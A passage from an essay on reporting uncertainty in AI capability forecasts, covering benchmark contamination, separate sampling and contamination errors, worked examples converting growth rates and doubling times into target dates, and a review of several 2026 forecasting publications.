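5. The rate without suspect benchmarks, an interval for the change, and the rule that made those benchmarks suspect.

*The Price of Intelligence* comes close to this in its abstract. It gives the rate chosen in advance with its interval, the range across all six combinations of method and benchmark set, and the drop after removing the flagged benchmarks. A reader who distrusts the main estimate can see the alternatives there without opening the appendix. The abstract has no breakdown value, although one would suit its claim that quality-adjusted prices fell faster than ordinary indices record.

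If there is room for only one interval, it should be the one that includes contamination uncertainty, with a brief note that the drift is an assumption.

### Listing statistical and systematic error separately

Particle physicists commonly report two errors with a result. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN reported the mass of the Higgs boson as 125.09 ± 0.21 (stat.) ± 0.11 (syst.) GeV. The first error comes from the finite number of collisions, and the second from sources such as imperfect detector calibration. If the two are independent, they combine as √(0.21² + 0.11²) = 0.24 GeV, which the collaborations also published.

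In the same form, the corrected growth rate in the running example is

0.49 ± 0.11 (sampling) ± 0.10 (contamination) units a year

These are 95% margins, but physicists usually quote one standard error, so a report should state the confidence level. Adding the margins in quadrature gives ± 0.15. Adding them directly would give ± 0.21, which is too wide unless the two errors are always in the same direction.

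Merging sampling error and contamination uncertainty into one interval has practical advantages. Someone who simulates future progress needs a single distribution for the growth rate, and many readers will remember only one interval. If a report gives two, they may quote the one for sampling error and forget the one for contamination.

The sampling error follows from the scatter of the data, but the contamination error here depends on a guess that the gap took two years to build up. Reporting the two separately lets a reader who thinks it took one year replace the contamination error without first having to extract the sampling error from a merged interval.

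Merging the two errors also causes trouble when someone averages several studies. Suppose ten studies use different models but the same benchmarks, and each has standard errors of 0.056 for sampling and 0.05 for contamination. Averaging reduces the sampling error to 0.018, but the contamination error stays at 0.05 because it is common to all ten studies. The standard error of the average is therefore √(0.018² + 0.05²) = 0.053. An analyst who sees only the merged error of 0.075 might divide it by √10 and get 0.024, less than half the correct value.

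The forecaster should therefore report both the separate errors and the combined result, with the separate errors first. If the evidence on drift is only a range, the forecaster should report that range separately from the sampling error and use the Imbens–Manski interval as the combined result. The half-width of a range is not a standard error, so it should not be added to the sampling error in quadrature.

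METR's March list of the uncertainties its intervals include and exclude is the closest thing to this convention in AI forecasting. It also shows why checking systematic errors one at a time isn't enough. Using only private tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 7 and 8, and so does correcting for noisy task lengths. Either change alone leaves the estimate well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra quotes, but making both lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the interval's lower end.

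### A model paragraph and chart

The running example could appear in print like this:

Frontier AI models gained 0.55 capability units a year from 2023 to late 2025 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.66, sampling error only), or a doubling time of 4.1 months (3.4 to 5.1). Test questions in training data may have raised the scores of newer models more than those of older ones. If this contamination is assumed to add a drift of 0.06 units a year (standard error 0.05) to measured growth, corrected growth is 0.49 units a year (0.34 to 0.64) and the doubling time is 4.6 months (3.5 to 6.6). The assumed drift is a gap of 0.12 units between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't, divided by the two years over which the gap is assumed to have built up. The gap is not statistically significant, and the growth data can't be used to check the assumed drift. The central estimate of the doubling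 time stays under six months unless total drift reaches 0.17 units a year, and under seven months unless it reaches 0.23. If measured growth is instead at its lower confidence limit of 0.44, these thresholds fall to 0.06 and 0.12. This analysis does not include a trend fitted without the developer-reported benchmarks.

The last sentence describes a gap in the evidence, and a forecaster with the raw scores should replace that sentence with a result. The paragraph gives two thresholds because a forecaster who reported only "under seven months" could have chosen that threshold after seeing which claim held up.

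A single chart can show most of this. The horizontal axis shows drift, from 0 to 0.25 units a year. The vertical axis shows the true growth rate, from 0.1 to 0.7, with matching doubling times on the right. A line slopes down from 0.55 at zero drift to 0.30 at a drift of 0.25, with a band extending 0.11 above and below it. Dashed horizontal lines mark doubling times of six and seven months, at growth rates of 0.376 and 0.322. A shaded column covers the plausible drifts, from 0 to 0.12, and a vertical bar at 0.06 shows the combined interval of 0.34 to 0.64.

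Readers can find their own estimate of the drift and read the growth rate above it. The left edge shows the uncorrected result, and the breakdown values are where the line and the lower edge of the band cross the dashed lines.

Most published charts plot capability against release date. On such a chart, the corrected trend should start at the same point as the measured one and be 0.12 units below it after two years. The corrected line will then run below most of the recent models. Readers may mistake this for a bad fit, so the caption should explain that the line estimates ability without inflation from contamination.

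### What forecasters print now

Current practice varies widely, as four publications from 2026 show. In January, METR published a note by a co-author of its time-horizon paper on how imprecise the horizons are. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which predicts when AI will automate its own development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic in December, compared two measures of progress. The fourth, a forecast from the spring, extrapolated from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April that was an unusually large jump in capability.

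| Publication | Interval | What it covers | Does contamination enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January | Yes, for each model's horizon | Choice of tasks and luck in the attempts | In words, as training on similar tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A range for the speed-up, and probabilities for milestones | METR's judgement, and differences between methods and forecasters | No term in the summary of methods |
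| Kaplan, December | None on the capability scores quoted in summaries | – | As the risk that labs game a measure |
| Mythos Preview extrapolation, spring | A range of doubling times | The choice of where the trend bends | In words, as tuning to internal tests |

None of the four is known to quantify contamination. That matters less for METR's note, which mainly warns readers against trusting small differences. Its author sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The author trusts the long-run slope more, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, but repeats a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has systematically misjudged those lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

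The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz calls the range for this speedup, 1.3 to 3, a "CI". Lifland and colleagues describe it as the values that would not surprise METR, which is looser and has no probability attached. An editor should ask which description is meant before anyone converts the range into a standard error.

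Readers can't easily check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A forecaster who relies on confidential evidence can still publish the assumed drift and a breakdown value, since neither reveals the data.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. When they conditioned their main model on that speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, total speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 correspond to AI-driven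 speed-ups of 1.2 and 2.4. Reporting the median dates for 1.2 and 2.4 as well would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of 1.7.

Some of their other methods are less exposed to contamination. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software work per point of the capability index. Inflation would add false points each year, but it would also lower the measured speed-up per point, so steady inflation largely cancels out. Another method uses developers' reports of how much AI helps them. Leaked questions don't affect these reports, although Lifland and colleagues warn that they may be too optimistic.

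Kaplan's comparison concerns *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before the training that teaches it to solve problems; a lower loss means better prediction. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

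Both summaries give the scores as single numbers. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini on its own index runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so a difference of 3 points could easily be noise, while one of 22 could not. (Epoch AI prints intervals for individual models but none for its headline slope of 14 points a year.)

Contamination matters to this argument because tuning a model to benchmark-like tasks after pretraining would also raise its score without changing its loss. It is unlikely to explain most of the 22 points. If Anthropic's index has about the same spacing as Epoch AI's, the 22 points equal roughly 0.9 of the running example's units, compared with a measured gap of 0.12. But the part of the 22 points due to real ability should be reported with an interval.

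Loss measured on private text can serve as a check on contamination. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models on a fixed dataset drawn from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Leaked public test questions are unlikely to have caused that change. Developers could still train on text that resembles the private code, and according to oaoage, one of Anthropic's objections to using loss as a limit is that developers can change it through their training choices. Loss also doesn't reflect improvements from later training, so it can support a benchmark trend but not replace it.

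The Mythos Preview extrapolation shows how much a growth rate measured over a short period can depend on where the trend is assumed to bend. Anthropic estimated that its models' growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year if the trend bent at Claude Opus 4.5, a speed-up of 1.9 times, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it bent at Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 4.3 times. Dividing a three-month doubling time by these factors gives 1.6 and 0.7 months, which the forecast used as its range. The range doesn't include errors in the scores themselves, and the forecast presented the result as a hypothetical.

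A small error in one score has a large effect on the growth rate here because the jump of about 8 points took only two months, which is a rate of about 48 points a year. If 2 of those points were extra inflation in the newest model's score, the rate would be 36 points a year. Over two years, the same 2 points would change the rate by only 1 point a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview was announced, was only 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview.

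### From a growth rate to a date

For steady growth,

time to a target = distance / growth rate = doublings needed × doubling time

The next table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable with its current tasks, and uses the example's fixed conversion from capability to horizons.

| Target | Doublings | Months, sampling error only | Months, with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
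| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 (12 to 17) | 16 (12 to 22) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 29 (24 to 36) | 32 (25 to 46) |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 42 (35 to 53) | 47 (36 to 68) |

Allowing for contamination moves the early end of the interval for the working year about one month later and the late end about ten months later. With a start in January 2027, the interval would change from December 2028–December 2029 to January 2029–October 2030.

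Dates stretch at the late end for the same reasons as doubling times, and more distant targets stretch every delay in proportion.

Correcting for contamination can change the probability of meeting a deadline more than the shift in forecast dates suggests. Reaching the working-year target within 30 months requires growth of at least 0.52 units a year. The probability of this is 68% under the uncorrected estimate and 33% under the corrected one. For a deadline of 48 months, the probability falls only from over 99% to 98%. Contamination therefore matters most for deadlines close to the median date.

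Inflating every score by the same amount leaves the estimated growth rate unchanged but makes the projected date for reaching a target too early. Suppose the current frontier is overrated by 0.12 capability units. On the example's conversion, a measured horizon of 16 hours then corresponds to a real one of about 10, and the extra distance to the target delays the projected date by nearly three months. If this error and the drift come from the same estimated gap, a simulation should draw the gap once per round and use it for both. Drawing them separately would understate how late the target could be reached.

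Changes in the assumed rate affect published forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimated doubling time fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If the doubling time is held constant from January 2026, that change alone would bring the date forward by 8 to 13 months.

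Other sources of uncertainty in a forecast date are often larger than contamination. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. In the table above, moving the target from one working year to ten adds 15 months at the corrected central rate. The shape of the trend can matter far more. According to METR's January note, the AI Futures model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and changing it can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050. A forecaster should show the effect of contamination next to these others, so that readers don't mistake the contamination-adjusted interval for total uncertainty.

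### Errors an editor can catch

The easiest error to spot is correcting the center of an interval but not its width. If the growth-rate interval is as wide after the correction as before, the forecaster has treated the drift as known exactly. The same check can miss this error in doubling times, because their intervals widen whenever the growth rate falls, even if the forecaster ignored the uncertainty in the drift.

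Counting contamination twice is harder to see because each step looks reasonable. A forecaster might drop the exposed benchmarks, find that growth falls from 0.55 to 0.49, and then subtract a drift of 0.06 to get 0.43. If the remaining benchmarks are clean, dropping the exposed ones has already removed the drift. A second subtraction is justified only by separate evidence of inflation on the remaining benchmarks. The editor should ask which scores the forecaster used to calculate the rate before correcting it.

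"We tested for contamination and found none" often means that the test result was not statistically significant. In the running example, the gap of 0.12 units has a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.32. Reporting this interval makes it clear that the result is compatible with both no inflation and inflation equal to more than half a year of measured progress. An editor can ask for the interval whenever a paper reports only a p-value or "not significant".

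The most tempting error is to correct only some of the growth rates, because people look hardest for flaws in results they dislike. Someone who doubts the apparent acceleration in 2024, when measured growth nearly doubled, might subtract a drift of 0.06 from the later rate only. That lowers the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one to 1.79, while subtracting the same drift from both rates raises it to 2.15. Correcting the later rate alone is valid only with evidence that drift began after the earlier period.

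The same applies to single models. When a new model does surprisingly well, a forecaster may refit its score without public tasks and leave older scores alone. METR avoided this by running the private-task comparison for all its models. Without the other results, the 40% fall for Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked like a general correction to the trend. Writing down the correction rule in advance, as *The Price of Intelligence* did for its main estimate, makes it much harder to correct only the unwelcome results.
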